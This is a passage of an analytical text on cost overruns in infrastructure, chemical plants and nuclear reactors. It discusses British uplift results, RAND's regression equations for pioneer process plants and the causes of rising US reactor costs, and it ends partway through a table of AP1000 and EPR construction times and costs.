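### British projects before and after the uplifts

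Britain was the first country to make the method compulsory. In a 2002 review for the Treasury, the consultancy Mott MacDonald found an average overrun of 38% across 50 large public projects from the previous 20 years. From 2003, the Treasury required uplifts on projects above £40 million, and the Department for Transport on those above £5 million.

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, examined 39 British transport projects approved under the new rule and completed before 2019. Their average overrun was 5%. Park also collected data on 68 American projects from the same period. Their planners had set budgets by Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many possible outcomes from assumptions about a project's risks.

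| Projects | Intended chance of staying within budget | Share that did | Average overrun | Median overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 British, with uplifts | 50% | 62% | 5% | −5% | 40 points |
| 68 American, without uplifts | 70% | 53% | 8% | 0% | 27 points |

The fall from 38% to 5% is less impressive than it looks. Park had to take the "before" figure from Mott MacDonald's review of public procurement in general, because British departments had destroyed the records of the older projects. But 35 of the 39 later projects were roads, which tend to have smaller overruns than other transport projects. Park also included only completed projects and measured from budgets set after full design, when much of the usual increase has already happened. Swedish projects overran by only 4% on average when measured from the go-ahead decision, so a figure near 5% may be due in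 large part to the late baseline.

The estimates also include contingency, money set aside for problems. Raising budgets by about 31% without changing what any project cost would cut the average overrun from 38% to 5% (1.38 ÷ 1.31 ≈ 1.05). An uplift is meant to work this way, so the drop is not evidence that construction became cheaper.

The American comparison addresses one alternative explanation, that estimating improved everywhere over the period. American budgets were meant to be more cautious than British ones, yet American projects exceeded theirs more often. But the average American overrun was only 8%, and without an earlier American figure nobody can tell how much it had changed. When Park raised the British budgets to the American 70% level, the difference in average overrun was statistically significant for all projects together but not, at the usual 5% threshold, for roads alone.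 The 62% success rate is also weak evidence that British planners did better than they intended, because 39 tosses of a fair coin would give at least 24 heads about one time in ten.

Some British projects still overran badly, and one cost 176% more than its budget. The standard deviation was 40 points, almost the same as the 39 points in the 2002 international sample. The samples differ, but correcting the average seems to have left the individual errors about as large as before, as in the student experiment.

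### Hong Kong, NASA and other tests

Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues report that Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016) analysed 25 road projects in Hong Kong and checked the distribution of their errors against 863 similar projects. This tested whether the foreign projects were suitable comparators, not whether later budgets held. Flyvbjerg's team had also applied the method to Hong Kong's high-speed railway when it was half built. Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain that they took the budget at that point as the baseline because they wanted to know whether the remaining money was likely to be enough.

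NASA also budgets to a stated probability, but estimates it differently. Since 2009 its policy has generally required large projects to have a 70% chance of meeting both their budget and their schedule, a probability called the joint cost and schedule confidence level. Analysts attach costs and uncertainties to the project's own schedule, add the risks the team has identified and simulate the project many times. This is mainly an inside view expressed in probabilities, like the simulations behind the American transport budgets.

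NASA replanned the Webb telescope in September 2011, after adopting this policy, and the project went on to exceed the new plan by 9% in cost and more than three years in schedule. As with the Edinburgh tram, one miss cannot discredit the method. For a first-of-a-kind project, a simulation can include a margin for problems nobody has listed, but the project's own plan gives no guide to how large that margin should be.

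Studies of reference class forecasting have had mixed results. A study of 420 public buildings in Turkey found that it improved early estimates, but that other statistical methods did better once the design was complete. A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found no urgent need for it, because the road administration's existing method worked well. Themsen (2019) followed a Danish public project costing billions of kroner and concluded that reference class forecasting had not made the project's estimates more accurate. He argued that the people who choose and apply the correction have their own interests.

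Many favourable results come from hindcasts, in which researchers apply the method to finished projects. Hindcasts show that past overruns would have helped to predict later ones, but they cannot show how sponsors behave when they know someone will correct their figures. This is why Park's data are valuable despite their faults.

### What a successful correction proves

If an uplift based on earlier projects brings the average overrun close to zero, that overrun was foreseeable from the records of those projects, so by the test used for cognitive causes the original estimates were at fault. But the uplift's success does not show why they were low. A 40% uplift on railways would work equally well if planners had been optimistic or dishonest, if funders had tended to select the underestimated lines, or if bad ground had regularly added 40% to costs and honest planners had not allowed for it.

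Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed about whether the method works regardless of why estimates are wrong. Flyvbjerg wrote in 2006 that it had little potential where political and economic pressure was the main source of error. Kahneman told Park that it should also correct deliberate understatement, provided that an independent agency carried out the check. Park regards the British results as support for Kahneman, and they are consistent with his view, but Park did not measure how many of the original estimates were deceptive.

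Better average forecasts do not always lead to better choices. In a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan (2022) found that uplifts reduced losses by screening out some bad dams. But because a single uplift is the same for well-planned and badly planned dams, the method also rejected dams that would have been worth building. On balance, it did not improve the projects' economic performance.

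### Whether a larger budget is simply spent

Critics of uplifts worry that managers and contractors will spend whatever a generous budget allows. Sponsors may also respond by lowering their first estimate. Suppose a railway will cost 140 and its sponsor would normally estimate 100, so a 40% uplift gives the right budget. If the sponsor anticipates the uplift and submits 80, the corrected budget is 112 and the project overruns by 25%.

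Park's British figures count against the strongest versions of both objections. Most of the projects finished within budget, and the median project cost about 5% less than its budget, which would be unlikely if managers always spent everything available. There is also no sign that sponsors cancelled out the uplifts by lowering their estimates. But the figures do not rule out some waste, since a road that could have cost 90 may cost 95 under a budget of 100. Percentage overruns cannot reveal this, so researchers would have to compare the costs of similar roads built with and without uplifts.

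Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok propose keeping the contingency in layers that managers can't easily reach and releasing it only when a real risk occurs. Funders may refuse to add the full 40% or 68%. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues suggest that a compromise of 20–30% could be the worst choice, because it would be too small to cover the likely overrun but large enough to encourage slack.

### Projects with few comparators

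The method depends on having enough similar projects. A narrow class resembles the planned project more closely but contains fewer cases, while a broad class mixes projects with very different risks. If a new project is like n earlier ones, with nothing to suggest that it will do better or worse, the chance that its overrun exceeds all of theirs is 1/(n + 1). With four earlier projects, a budget that would have covered the worst of them still has a 20% chance of being too small. Cutting that risk to 10% using the record alone requires at least nine earlier projects. The same limit applies to any forecaster, human or AI, who has only the record.

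The planning fallacy is hard to apply to a first-of-a-kind plant. *Knowledge of Previous Tasks* points out that the theory assumes people have information about earlier tasks and ignore it, but such a plant has no close predecessors.

Defenders of the method, such as Flyvbjerg (2006), answer that the outside view has the greatest advantage for projects that managers in a particular place or organisation have never attempted. This is convincing for a city's first metro, because other cities have built metros, but less so for a technology that nobody has built anywhere.

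For that harder case, Brown, Lux and Cowan (2024) propose basing budgets for fusion power plants on overruns in other kinds of project with similar novelty and complexity. The budget then depends heavily on which kind is chosen. The review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues gives average overruns of 40% for railways, 73% for information technology and 96% for dams, so a fusion plant estimated at 100 would get a budget of 140, 173 or 196. Any of these may be better than adding nothing, but there is no record of earlier fusion plants to help choose between them.

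Critics such as Love and Pinto object that past frequencies measure known risks and can't account for problems of a kind nobody has met. The objection is overstated for roads and railways, whose records include many problems that planners did not foresee. It is stronger for a new reactor or chemical process, because there is no reason to assume that its surprises will cost about as much as those of a dam.

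Tests on rare or unusual work only partly support the defenders of reference class forecasting. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) tried four reference classes, ranging from construction in general to office finishing works, on one construction project. Their forecasts beat the conventional methods only when the class resembled the project closely enough. Lordan-Perret and colleagues (2023) studied the decommissioning of nine American nuclear plants and found that traditional estimates could be better at moderate confidence levels, while reference class forecasting tended to be better for setting very cautious budgets. The construction scholar Graham Winch argues that planners need a measure of how unusual a project is before they can judge which others to compare it with.

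## Studies that measure how new the technology was

In the late 1970s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, found a way to measure the novelty of a chemical plant and relate it to the plant's overrun. The US Department of Energy needed to know what it would cost to make liquid fuel from coal and shale, and estimates for such plants had risen for a decade, even after adjusting for inflation. Merrow, Chapel and Worthing (1979), in *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies*, began by reviewing earlier work on weapons, public works and process plants. Three factors were common to the estimating errors in all of these fields: how completely designers had defined the system when they estimated its cost, later changes to its scope, and how much innovation it contained. Researchers did not agree on how much each factor mattered.

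In *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) set out to measure how new a plant's technology was. They studied commercial chemical, oil and minerals plants because too few synthetic fuel plants existed for a statistical study. Thirty-four companies, which together made well over half of US chemical sales in 1978, supplied confidential records on 44 plants in the United States and Canada. The average plant cost $175 million in 1980 dollars. For each plant, the company provided about 400 items of information on the technology, the site, the successive estimates, the problems during development and the output after start-up. The researchers asked for plants that departed in some way from earlier ones, but also accepted some standard plants for comparison. They told the companies not to choose a plant solely because it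 had missed its cost or output targets.

### Estimates at five stages

Forty of the plants had usable cost records, with 106 estimates between them. A process plant normally goes through research and development, project definition, detailed engineering, construction and start-up, and estimators produce a new figure at several of these stages. During project definition, the owner settles the scope and layout and starts to examine the site. The estimates were too low on average at every stage, whereas the industry had expected them to scatter evenly around the final cost, within a range that narrowed as the work advanced.

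| Class of estimate | When estimators make it | Range the industry expected | Average cost growth ratio | Standard deviation | Number of estimates | Overrun at the average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | During research and development | 0.60–1.40 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 7 | 104% |
| 1 | Before project definition ends | 0.70–1.30 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 18 | 61% |
| 2 | End of project definition | 0.80–1.20 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 30 | 28% |
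| 3 | Engineering at least 30% complete | 0.90–1.10 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 27 | 20% |
| 4 | Engineering nearly complete | 0.95–1.05 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 24 | 8% |

Class 2 is the closest match to the baseline in the transport studies, because a company that pays for full engineering has in practice decided to build. The overrun at that stage is 28%, the same as the average for the 258 transport projects, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the RAND ratios exclude the effects of events outside the project.

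Merrow and colleagues removed those effects before calculating the ratios. They replaced each company's inflation forecast with actual inflation and adjusted nine estimates for plants whose owners had later changed the capacity or the products. They also subtracted what the companies reported spending because of strikes, bad weather, shortages and regulations that came into force after the estimate. Together, these outside factors accounted for about a quarter of the average underestimate, which was 27% of the final cost. The companies supplied the figures for strikes and regulations and had a motive to blame outsiders, so those figures are more likely to be too high than too low.

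The researchers admit that they were almost completely wrong to expect the rapid changes in environmental and safety rules in the 1970s to be a major source of error. New rules did make plants more expensive, but estimators had usually allowed for them, and only ten of the 40 plants ran into a rule that nobody had anticipated. An institutional cause can therefore add a lot to a plant's cost without adding much to its overrun.

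Changes in scope also mattered less than the industry believed, mainly because Merrow and colleagues defined the term strictly. They counted an owner's decision to build a larger plant as a change in scope, but not a clean-up unit that engineers added because the plant wouldn't run without it. They called that a design modification and kept its cost in the overrun. Only five of the 40 plants had a change in scope by this definition. In everyday use the term covers both kinds of change, so a project manager who blames "scope changes" may be describing something the designers didn't know.

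### What goes into the equation

To explain the remaining error, the researchers used multiple regression, a method that finds the weights with which several measurements together best predict another. They predicted the cost growth ratio (estimated cost divided by actual cost) with this equation:

ratio = 1.122 − 0.00297 N − 0.02125 I − 0.01137 S + 0.00111 L − d × P

- N is the percentage of the estimated cost that goes on technology with no previous commercial use. Every 10 points of N lower the ratio by about 0.03. It predicted the error better than the other measures of novelty they tried, such as the number of new process steps or whether the plant was the first of its type in North America.
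- I is a score from 0 to 5 for how much trouble impurities caused during development. Impurities build up in processes that recycle material or use catalysts, and they can corrode the equipment. A score for corrosion worked nearly as well. Each point lowers the ratio by about 0.02.
- S is the number of linked process steps, new or old. Each step lowers the ratio by about 0.01, probably because a longer chain gives estimators more to overlook.
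- L, for inclusiveness, is the percentage of three items that the estimate covers: land, initial stocks such as spare parts and catalysts, and the wages of staff before the plant opens. An estimate with all three has a ratio 0.11 higher than one with none. Merrow and colleagues suspect that these items stand in for the general level of detail.
- P is the project definition score, from 2 for complete to 8 for none. It adds a score for the progress of engineering to the average of four scores for knowledge of the site: the arrangement of units, soil and water, environmental requirements, and health and safety requirements.
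- d is the weight on project definition. It is 0.06361 if the process was still in research and development at the time of the estimate, and 0.04011 if it had reached the demonstration stage or gone beyond it.

Each plant gets one of the two values of d. Poor definition does about 50 percent more damage to an estimate if the process is still in development. Merrow and colleagues think that site information is less useful to an estimator who does not yet understand the process. For example, nobody can design the waste treatment for a site without knowing what waste the plant will produce.

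### A worked example

An early estimate puts the cost of a hypothetical plant at 100, with half of that for new technology. The process is still in research and development, has six steps, and scores 4 for impurities. The estimate covers one of the three checklist items, and project definition scores 6.

| Term | Value | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | +1.122 |
| New technology | 50% | −0.149 |
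| Impurities | 4 | −0.085 |
| Process steps | 6 | −0.068 |
| Inclusiveness | 33% | +0.037 |
| Project definition, process in development | 6 | −0.382 |
| Predicted ratio | | 0.475 |

A ratio of 0.475 means a plant estimated at 100 should cost about 210, an overrun of 110%. The largest deduction is for poor definition. If the owner had the best possible paperwork, with inclusiveness at 100% and definition at 2, the predicted ratio would rise to 0.80 and the overrun would fall to 24%.

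That improvement is partly hypothetical, because no estimate in the sample reached full definition before research and development ended. Owners can't complete the paperwork while they are still developing the process. If development is over by the time of the better estimate, the lower value of d applies and the ratio is 0.85. The plant still costs 210 in this example, but the estimate is now 179 instead of 100.

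The equation can also show what happens if the novelty disappears and the poor paperwork stays:

| Plant | Predicted ratio | Overrun |
|---|---|---|
| New technology, poor paperwork, still in development | 0.48 | 110% |
| New technology, full paperwork, development finished | 0.85 | 18% |
| Standard technology with no impurity trouble, poor paperwork | 0.85 | 18% |
| Standard technology with no impurity trouble, full paperwork | 1.08 | −8% |

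Either change alone removes about 84% of the overrun, so by the root cause test, novelty is responsible for about 84% of it and so is poor definition. The two shares overlap, as in the earlier example of the redesign and the slow licensing. An engineer who blames the new process and an auditor who blames skimped planning could both cite this equation.

### How far to trust the equation

The equation accounts for 83% of the variation in the ratios, an unusually good fit for a study of overruns, and it predicts 83% of the estimates to within ten percentage points. The typical error is about 0.083. An error of that size in either direction puts the example plant's final cost between 179 and 255, so even a planner who used the equation would have needed a wide margin.

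The equation probably fits the sample better than it would fit new plants. Merrow and colleagues tried many variables before choosing the ones in it, including more than twenty checklist items to find the three used to measure inclusiveness, and some may have been chosen by chance. The 106 estimates also come from only 40 plants, and all the estimates for one plant share its impurity score, so they are not 106 independent pieces of evidence about impurities. Merrow and colleagues warn that the coefficients are unlikely to be exact for other plants, and they advise companies to fit a similar equation to their own records.

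RAND also published the *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (Horvath, 1983), which explains how to apply the results to a new plant. Some companies had already begun adding contingency because of the research, so an official who applied the equation to their estimates would correct the same error twice. RAND had foreseen this problem in the 1981 study.

The companies took part voluntarily. Most that declined were small firms without the staff to assemble the data, while others had incomplete records or considered the information too sensitive. As in the transport samples, firms with good records probably estimate better than the rest, and abandoned plants are missing, so errors across the industry were probably larger. The plants date from the 1960s and 1970s, long before today's computer models of chemical processes. The researchers saw no improvement in estimating over the roughly 12 years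 sampled, but that is weak evidence about the four decades since.

### Plants that ran below their design output

Besides cost data, the researchers had monthly output as a percentage of design capacity for 43 plants. They looked at months 7 to 12 after start-up, when ordinary early problems should be over. Owners usually assume output of 85–95% of capacity in their financial plans. The average was 72%, and 22 plants were below 85%. Nearly a quarter produced half of their design output or less, and companies permanently lowered their expectations for many of these.

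Such shortfalls can do more financial damage than a moderate cost overrun. Merrow and colleagues calculated the oil price a hypothetical $1.6 billion shale oil plant would need to earn a 15% return. If the plant ran at 85% of design output over its life, it would need less than $40 a barrel. At 50%, it would need more than $60. If it ran at 30% for the first three years and then recovered to 90%, it would still need more than $50, because early income is worth the most.

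A second regression explains 90% of the variation in output:

output (% of design) = 85.8 − 9.7 × new steps + 0.33 × B − 4.1 × waste score − 17.9 if the plant handles solids

B is the percentage of the plant's heat and mass balance equations that are based on real data from earlier plants. These equations track the energy and material that enter and leave each step, and engineers use them to size every pump, pipe and vessel. Without data from an earlier plant, they have to work from theory. The waste score rates difficulty with waste handling during development, from 0 to 5. A plant that processes solids, with two new steps, half of its equations based on real data and a waste score of 2, should reach about 57% of design output, compared with about 75% for the same plant handling liquids or gases.

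The number of new steps in a process plant predicts its output better than the new steps' share of its cost does. The steps form a chain, so a cheap unit that fails can stop an expensive one. If a plant has five new steps and each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five work together only 59% of the time. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94% of design output, compared with 66% for the rest. Once the researchers had allowed for the number of new steps, the total number of steps made no difference to output.

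The 15 plants that processed mainly solids averaged 49% of design output, and the other 28 averaged 84%. The solids plants had only slightly more new steps, but their designers had real data for about a quarter of the balance equations, compared with nearly 70% at the other plants. Merrow and colleagues strongly suspect that engineers understand the behaviour of solids much less well than that of liquids and gases, and that experience with one solid is therefore a poor guide to the next. The gap in output is the study's best evidence for a physical cause, because it's hard to see why managers of solids plants would be more optimistic or dishonest than managers of liquids plants.

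### Physical ignorance or ignored warnings

Merrow and colleagues attribute the effect of novelty mainly to what designers cannot know. When a process is new, the design team identifies some of the uncertainties, studies them closely and budgets for them. Other problems stay hidden until detailed engineering or start-up. Fixing them almost always adds cost, whether the fix is a better alloy, an extra unit to remove impurities or storage tanks to cover breakdowns. Such problems often look obvious afterwards ("Everybody knows that stuff turns into concrete"), but the researchers think people can foresee only so many of them in a complex system.

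They also insist that the traits in their equations can be measured long before a company spends serious money. A planner knows at the outset that half of the plant will be new and nobody has surveyed the site. If such plants regularly cost twice their early estimates, a planner who leaves the estimate at 100 is ignoring a warning, and by the usual test the error is cognitive. A planner using the equation would have budgeted 210.

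Both accounts can be true. The share of new technology in a plant roughly predicts the total cost of surprises, but not which vessel will corrode. A more accurate budget would not make the plant cheaper. Making it cheaper would require finding the corrosion problem before the design is final, which takes knowledge of the process.

The claim that planners could have known all this early holds for the number of process steps and the state of the paperwork, but it is less convincing for impurities. The companies filled in the questionnaires after they had finished the plants, and they scored the trouble that impurities had actually caused. An engineer in the middle of the research would not always have known that score. Hindsight may also have raised it for plants that had gone badly, as it may have raised the ratings of uniqueness in the study of information technology projects.

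No single company could have calculated the equation before 1981, because it depends on records that 34 firms released only under confidentiality agreements. Most of the plants a company builds are standard, and its usual methods work reasonably well for them, so its average overrun gives little warning about pioneer plants. Merrow and colleagues add that many firms kept no central records or never analysed them, and that managers treated each bad project as a special case that would not recur. These failings are partly institutional. A careful estimator could have known that plants using new technology tend to cost more than expected, but probably not by how much.

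A third explanation, which the researchers did not test, is selection. The sample contains only plants that companies chose to build, and this selection may have raised the sample's overruns, especially for new processes. Many chemical and oil companies required an after-tax return of 25–40% before they would build a plant with unproven technology. They saw this as protection against overruns, but a stricter test strengthens the selection effect. Some of the weight on new technology could therefore reflect how companies choose projects.

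Deliberate understatement also played some part. In several cases managers rejected an estimate as too high, and the estimators cut the contingency and adopted more hopeful assumptions. The reduced estimates were usually further from the final cost than the ones they replaced. Merrow and colleagues left them out of the analysis, so the equation covers only estimates that nobody had ordered lowered. They had also heard widespread distrust of figures from firms that develop a process in order to sell it. But private owners, unlike cities competing for grants, pay for their own overruns, and their early estimates were still only about half of the final cost.

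### Larger projects and the institutions around them

The 1981 study can't measure institutional causes, because the researchers subtracted the costs of unexpected regulation and strikes before they began their analysis. They could not estimate the cost of poor management, and none of the management traits they recorded was related strongly enough to overruns to be useful. The plants were also modest in size, and many process plants stand next to an existing one, where the owner already knows the ground and the authorities.

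In a later RAND study of much bigger projects, *Understanding the Outcomes of Mega-Projects*, Merrow, McDonnell and Arguden (1988) examined 52 civilian projects that cost between $500 million and more than $10 billion in 1984 dollars. Their recommendations put far more emphasis on institutions. They advise sponsors to include cultural, linguistic, legal and especially political factors in project definition, alongside engineering, and to train managers to watch the project's institutional surroundings as closely as its internal organisation.

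In the 1981 study, an unexpected rule counted as bad luck, not the estimator's fault. The 1988 recommendations imply that sponsors of very large projects can study law and politics in advance, much as they study the soil. If so, some of the costs that the earlier researchers classed as external might be due to poor project definition, and the share they attributed to outside events would depend on how much investigation one thinks a sponsor should do. However, a recommendation is weaker evidence than a coefficient, and it does not show how much of an overrun better political preparation would prevent.

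The third recommendation is that sponsors should ask whether new technology, construction techniques or design approaches are essential to the project's purpose. The 1981 study had reached a similar conclusion from the plants it examined. Companies seeking the best possible plant often introduced several innovations at once when they could have introduced each alone. The plants that produced less than 40% of their design output had four or more new steps, and their designers lacked real data for most of the balance equations. Owners can therefore avoid some of the physical risk in a first-of-a-kind project, although they have little choice when the new steps in a process depend on one another.

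### Weapons, medicines and power stations

Military researchers had linked novelty to overruns before anyone studied them at chemical plants. Andrew Marshall and William Meckling, also at RAND, examined 22 American aircraft and missile programmes from 1945 to 1958. According to *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, a book appendix, the average overrun was 79% after adjusting for inflation, and programmes that needed a larger advance in knowledge tended to overrun by more. Many later studies have found the same relationship.

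A team led by the economist Edwin Mansfield made a more controlled comparison, using the records of two American drug companies from 1950 to 1967. The companies had sorted their development projects by type, and the types differed in how much had to be new.

| Company | Type of project | Number of projects | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | New chemical entities | 17 | 125% |
| A | Compounded products | 29 | 70% |
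| A | Alternative dosage forms | 29 | 51% |
| B | New products | 36 | 175% |
| B | Product improvements | 33 | 41% |

Projects in the same company share much of their management and many of their estimating habits, so neither easily explains the large differences within each firm. One company also estimated better than the other and improved over time, while the other did not. Even a new form of an existing medicine overran by half, so something other than novelty was raising the figures for all types of project.

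The same appendix lists average overruns, in constant prices, from a 2014 study of energy projects: 117% for nuclear reactors, 71% for hydroelectric dams, 13% for thermal power plants, 8% for wind farms and 1% for solar farms. Dams overran far more than solar farms even though engineers have been building them for much longer, so the age of a technology is not decisive. A likely reason is that each dam has to fit a valley and foundations that no earlier dam has used, while a solar farm repeats one small factory-made unit thousands of times. The average for a type of technology is therefore a poor guide to how much of a particular project is new, which is what the RAND researchers measured plant by plant.

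A more recent study of cost escalation, described in the trade journal Power Magazine, again found technological maturity to be a decisive factor. It also found that escalation was 37% higher in high-income economies than in low-income ones, and 74% higher in North America than in sub-Saharan Africa. According to the magazine, dense regulation and layers of oversight may raise the risk of higher costs. But if richer countries build more of the first plants of each type, novelty could account for part of the gap. Cost records for the same design in several countries would help separate the effects of regulation and novelty.

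## The same reactor designs built at different times and in different countries

Nuclear power stations allow a comparison that chemical plants and railways seldom do, because utilities have built some reactor designs many times, in different decades and under different governments. Steel and water behave the same way in every country, so if one copy of a design costs three times as much as another, the reason must be something else, such as the workforce, the regulator, the supply chain or the ground under the plant. A problem that turns up in every copy is more likely to come from the design.

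Copies are rarely exact, however, because owners adapt a plant to its site and regulators ask for changes. A problem common to all copies may also have a common institutional cause, such as a single supplier or a worldwide tightening of safety rules.

Researchers usually compare reactors by overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built overnight, with no interest on loans. They divide this by the plant's electrical capacity to get dollars per kilowatt.

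### Rising costs of repeated American designs

Planners generally expect later copies of a reactor to be cheaper, and they express this as a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time the total capacity built doubles. If cost is proportional to x^(−b), where x is cumulative capacity, the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). The Generation IV International Forum, a group of countries that develop advanced reactors together, assumes a 6% rate in its guidelines once builders have installed 8 gigawatts of a design, roughly eight large reactors.

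In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) tested whether costs fell with repeated construction at 107 American plants. The industry-wide learning rate was −115%, meaning that cost rose to about 2.15 times its previous level with each doubling of cumulative capacity. Because this average could hide designs that became cheaper, they also examined separately the four standard designs that had passed 8 gigawatts. All four became more expensive as more were built. The first plant was the cheapest of its design in three cases and among the cheapest in the fourth.

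Being first therefore can't explain why American reactors became so expensive. Repetition may not have caused the increase either, because utilities built the later copies under stricter safety rules and with less productive construction crews. Costs were already rising when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. They rose faster afterwards, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, required design changes at plants already under construction.

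French reactors help to separate the effect of repeating a design from the effect of construction date. In the Belfer Center's *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, the transcript of a talk at Harvard, the energy researcher Shangwei Liu says that French costs stayed stable while the country repeated one model and rose when it moved to a new one. France had a centralised regulator and tried hard to standardise, whereas almost every American plant was different. Berthélemy and Rangel, cited by Eash-Gates and colleagues, found that standardisation lowered costs in both countries and that design innovation raised them.

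Eash-Gates and colleagues used a Department of Energy database that divides the cost of one Westinghouse design into 61 accounts. Indirect costs, which pay for engineering, supervision, scheduling, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, made up 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Direct costs, which pay for the materials, equipment and labour that go into the physical plant, made up the rest. The reactor had nominally stayed the same, so most of the increase came from the way people organised and checked the work. The database's compilers blamed new safety rules and designers' reactions to them, rework, late drawings, inflexible quality checks and low morale, but did not say how much each had added. The 72% comes from cost models of a single design, so it may not hold for others.

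Work on site also slowed. Across American construction, the amount of material workers placed per hour fell by about 14% over the period. In nuclear construction it fell five to six times as fast, with a steep drop between 1979 and 1980. Interviews with craft workers at the time suggested that they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because materials and tools were missing, work areas were overcrowded or crews from different trades got in each other's way.

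The rise in cost was an overrun because the estimators did not expect it. In the years after Three Mile Island, workers placed steel and concrete two to three times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assume. At the two most recent American sites, Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina, they placed steel three to four times more slowly than the guidelines assume and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. Estimators could have corrected part of this error by using records from the 1980s, so that part has a cognitive cause. Even then, they would have overestimated the speed of concrete placement by a factor of roughly three to six.

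### Well-run and badly run plants in the same year

Copies of the same design finished at the same time could differ greatly in cost. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compares two cost models from the same federal database, both of a 1,144-megawatt reactor entering service in 1987. In the model based on median construction experience, the reactor cost $2.53 billion before interest and took 98 months to build. In the better-experience model, which represents a small group of the cheapest plants, it cost $1.46 billion and took 72 months.

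Both models have the same country, year, regulator and reactor type, so a large part of the gap must reflect how well people ran the work. Some of it may be luck, because a group of the cheapest plants will include some with easy sites and few mishaps.

With interest, the gap comes to $1.31 billion. Forsyth and colleagues attributed 47.7% of it to rework, 30.1% to low productivity, 18.2% to extra interest and 4.0% to late supplies. These percentages come from a model with assumed inputs. For example, the researchers set productivity at the median plant to 75% of that at the better one, a figure they took from Vogtle. They also assigned 36% of the responsibility for rework to the regulator, because they assumed the regulator was responsible when builders started with an incomplete design. An analyst who blamed the owner for starting too early would assign that share to management and none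 to the regulator.

### Splitting a cost increase among its causes

Eash-Gates and colleagues looked more closely at the containment building, the airtight structure of steel and concrete around the reactor. It is the largest safety-grade structure in a plant, and its simple shape allowed them to take the dimensions from public drawings. They calculated its direct cost per watt by adding up, for each material:

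(V ÷ Q) × (f × p + w ÷ v)

V is the volume of the structure, Q the plant's electrical capacity, f the fraction of the volume that the material fills and p the material's price. The last term is the labour cost per cubic metre, which is the hourly wage w divided by v, the volume that one worker places in an hour. If workers place concrete half as fast, the labour cost doubles.

Several of these variables changed at once, and they multiply each other. The same difficulty arose with the hypothetical plant whose cost went from 100 to 240 because of a redesign and slow licensing and site work. Eash-Gates and colleagues dealt with it by using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. For a single cost that rises from C₁ to C₂:

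contribution of a variable = L × ln(factor by which it changed the cost)

L = (C₂ − C₁) ÷ ln(C₂ ÷ C₁)

For the hypothetical plant, L is 140 ÷ ln 2.4, or about 160. The redesign multiplied the cost by 1.5, so it contributes 160 × ln 1.5, or about 65. The slow licensing and site work multiplied the cost by 1.6, so their contribution is 160 × ln 1.6, or about 75. Averaging over the two orders gives almost the same figures, so these too differ from what removing one cause would save.

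Between 1976 and 1987 the dimensions of the containment stayed the same, and its cost rose mainly because workers placed steel 40% more slowly and concrete 50% more slowly. Between 1987 and 2017 the design changed. In the older design, a steel liner and a concrete wall act together. Westinghouse separated them in its AP1000 reactor so that air could flow between them and cool the plant in an emergency without pumps. Each layer then had to stand on its own, so the steel became five times as thick. The thicker steel accounted for 70% of the increase. The later period accounted for 80% of the rise in direct cost between 1976 and 2017.

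The researchers then traced each variable to the human activities behind it. They attributed roughly 30% of the increase to research and development and 70% to changes in procedure on site. About 30 percentage points of that 70% came from inspections and other safety measures that directly interrupted the work. The rest came from a decline in performance, which they call "worsening despite doing", with causes such as low morale and missing tools.

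These shares depend on judgement. The researchers assigned the slower work after 1976 to all three categories because new quality rules, on-site inspectors and poor management all affected it. The 30% for research and development also looks low compared with the effect of the thicker steel, probably in part because cheaper steel and quicker placement of the shell offset some of the new design's cost.

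The 30% share for direct safety interference is not the total cost of regulation, because safety was also one of the aims of the new design and changing rules may have lowered morale. The shares are weak evidence about a whole power station, because the containment's direct cost was only 3–4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, and full data on indirect costs for 2017 did not yet exist.

None of the study's categories covers physical causes. Westinghouse's engineers knew their steel shell would be thicker and chose it for simplicity and safety. The study explains why reactors became expensive, but it does not measure how much builders spent dealing with facts they discovered along the way.

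Eash-Gates and colleagues also estimated that automated construction would cut the cost of the 2017 containment by 34%, and that high-strength steel and concrete would cut it by 37%. With either change, it would still cost more than the 1976 building. In MIT News' *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.*, one of the researchers, Jessika Trancik, argues for designs that can cope with changes in site conditions and rules, so that engineers don't have to redesign parts at the last minute.

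### The AP1000 and the EPR in five countries

In the 2000s, utilities in several countries ordered two new reactor designs. The AP1000 produces about 1,100 megawatts, relies on gravity and natural circulation for emergency cooling, and is built largely from prefabricated modules. The EPR, from the French company Areva, produces about 1,600 megawatts and uses several duplicate sets of conventional safety equipment.

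The table gives the construction time of the first reactor at each plant, from first structural concrete to commercial operation, and the cost of the whole plant. Olkiluoto and Flamanville each have one reactor of the new type, and the others have two.

| Plant | Construction began | Planned time | Actual time | Early estimate | Final or latest cost | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanmen, China (AP1000) | April 2009 | 3.5 years | 9.4 years | 32.4 billion yuan | 50 billion yuan | 54% |
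| Haiyang, China (AP1000) | September 2009 | 3.5 years | 9.1 years | – | – | – |
| Vogtle, US (AP1000) | March 2013 | about 3.5 years | 10.3 years | $14 billion | $31–35 billion | 121–150% |
| Summer, US (AP1000) | March 2013 | about 4 years | abandoned after 4.4 years | $9.8 billion | $24 billion, projected | 145% |
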